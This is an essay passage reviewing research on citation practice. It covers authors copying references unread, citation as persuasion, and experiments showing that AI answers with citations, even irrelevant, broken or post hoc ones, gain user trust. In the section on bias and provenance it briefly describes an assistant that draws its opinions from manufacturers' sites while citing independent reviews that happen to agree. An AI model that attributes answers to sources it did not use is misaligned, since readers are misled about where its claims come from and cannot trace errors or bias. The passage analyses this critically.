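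*Theory of citing* (2011) explains that the 20% applies only to authors who found the paper in another paper's reference list. When those who found it directly are included, a paper with ten citations has had about four readers. *An introduction to the theory of citing* acknowledges that authors who misprint a reference are less likely than others to have read the paper. Some authors also repeated their own earlier misprints. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reports that allowing for this reduces the 196 misprints to 157, which would raise the simple ratio from 23% to 29%.

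*How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity, reports that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought the true share was about 50%. But Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate could also be too high, because they counted people as readers even if they had only taken the reference from a trusted database. The misprints are good evidence that copying was common, but they don't show exactly how common it was.

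### References as persuasion

In 1977, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert described referencing as persuasion. On this account, authors cite papers their readers already respect to win those readers over, whether or not the papers influenced the work. The traditional view is that references acknowledge intellectual debts.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede et al., 2020), which surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their own references. They said that 54% of the references had at most a minor influence on their research choices. They had found about 58% before starting the project or early in it, and the rest between the middle of the project and peer review. References found later had less influence, and the authors knew their contents less well.

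These results partly fit Gilbert's account. However, the survey found that famous papers were more likely to have had a major influence on the work citing them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if authors cited mainly to impress readers. The estimated chance of a major influence rose from 6.2% for a reference with one citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, a preliminary version of the study, had reported that authors knew famous references less well, but the full study reversed this finding.

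The survey relies on authors to say what influenced them, and people are often wrong about that. They may also overestimate how much a famous paper shaped their work. When Teplitskiy and colleagues showed authors that other papers had rarely cited a reference, the authors rated its quality lower.

A citation found after the answer isn't necessarily a bad one. *Should You Read What You Cite?* (2026), from the blog 4gravitons, argues that authors who cite a paper to substantiate a claim should read at least the paper's full justification for it. Reading matters less when a citation gives context or follows a convention. But these citations all look the same on the page. Reviewers may not catch the difference, since people interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) described a review process with few procedures for checking citations.

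### When the source actually used matters

A citation found after the answer is still useful to someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true, as long as the source supports it. A nurse checking the usual dose of a drug needs a reliable source that states it, whether or not the model used that source. Readers may want citations most often for this kind of checking. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more, and people chose medical claims more often than any other kind.

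Someone tracing an error needs more than a citation that supports the answer. As with van Dort and Heuss's medical system, correcting the cited document won't fix an answer that came from somewhere else.

If a journal retracts a study, a hospital may want to recheck every answer its AI assistant based on that study. Searching the assistant's citations would miss answers that used the study but cited something else. It would also flag answers that cited the study without using it, which is less dangerous but wastes time.

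Bias can be even harder to spot. An assistant that recommends medical equipment might take its opinions from manufacturers' websites, then cite independent reviews that happen to agree. A reader could check every citation, find them all correct, and still not learn that the recommendations came from manufacturers.

There is little direct evidence about how much people benefit from seeing the true origin of an answer. The closest is *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), which tested chatbot citations that link a claim about data to the analysis behind it. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with computer code or no explanation. This suggests the citations helped people judge the claims, but the experiments didn't compare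 them with citations attached afterwards. People may have benefited from seeing steps that were easy to read rather than from seeing the steps actually used.

### Citations and readers' trust

Readers often trust an answer more because it has citations, even if the citations are useless. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI-written search answers on subjects such as inflation and gun control. Adding links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Valid links had no greater effect than broken or made-up ones. However, the effect on trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects, and the experiment measured what people said about the answers, not whether they acted on them.

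*Search Arena* (2025) found something similar in users' choices between answers from AI search systems. In its statistical model, an answer's appeal rose about as much with the number of irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as with the number of supporting ones (0.29). The study didn't randomly assign users to see more or fewer citations, so other features of the answers may have contributed.

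Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations that were post hoc by design. They invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT anything, then used the finished answer as a web search query and attached the top result or the top five. Some participants instead saw links taken from other people's questions. People rated their trust at 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

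Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their evidence is weak. Citations raised the rating by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of only about 0.13. Their analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which can make small effects look more certain than they are.

Participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, by moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. They trusted these answers less than the ones they didn't check, perhaps because people check when they are already suspicious. When participants checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations.

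In a larger experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Labels showing sources had small effects on trust, often no different from having no label, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. However, participants could not open the sources, because they saw only a screenshot. The same researchers also surveyed 1,000 users of AI systems, and only 14 said that they always verify answers.

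Real sources can help people reject wrong answers, though. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested this with 308 people and deliberately difficult questions. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when it offered no explanation.

| The AI's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |

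People opened a source in only about a quarter of cases, so *Show me the evidence* (2026) suggests that the benefit may have come more from how credible the sources looked than from what they contained. That can't be the whole explanation, because credible-looking links should also have made the wrong answers more convincing. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may simply have been more careful, but the sources were also accurate enough to make checking them worthwhile.

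Experts seem harder to impress with citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers had access to the sources but may not have read them. They tended to prefer answers with fewer citations but a wider range of sources, though both effects were small. Four language models judging the same answers preferred a wider range of sources more strongly than the researchers did, although the models couldn't open any of them.

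Some people also take a citation as a record of where the answer came from. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one participant said a citation "kind of implies" that ChatGPT was giving the information because it came from that source. That inference would have been false for every citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment.
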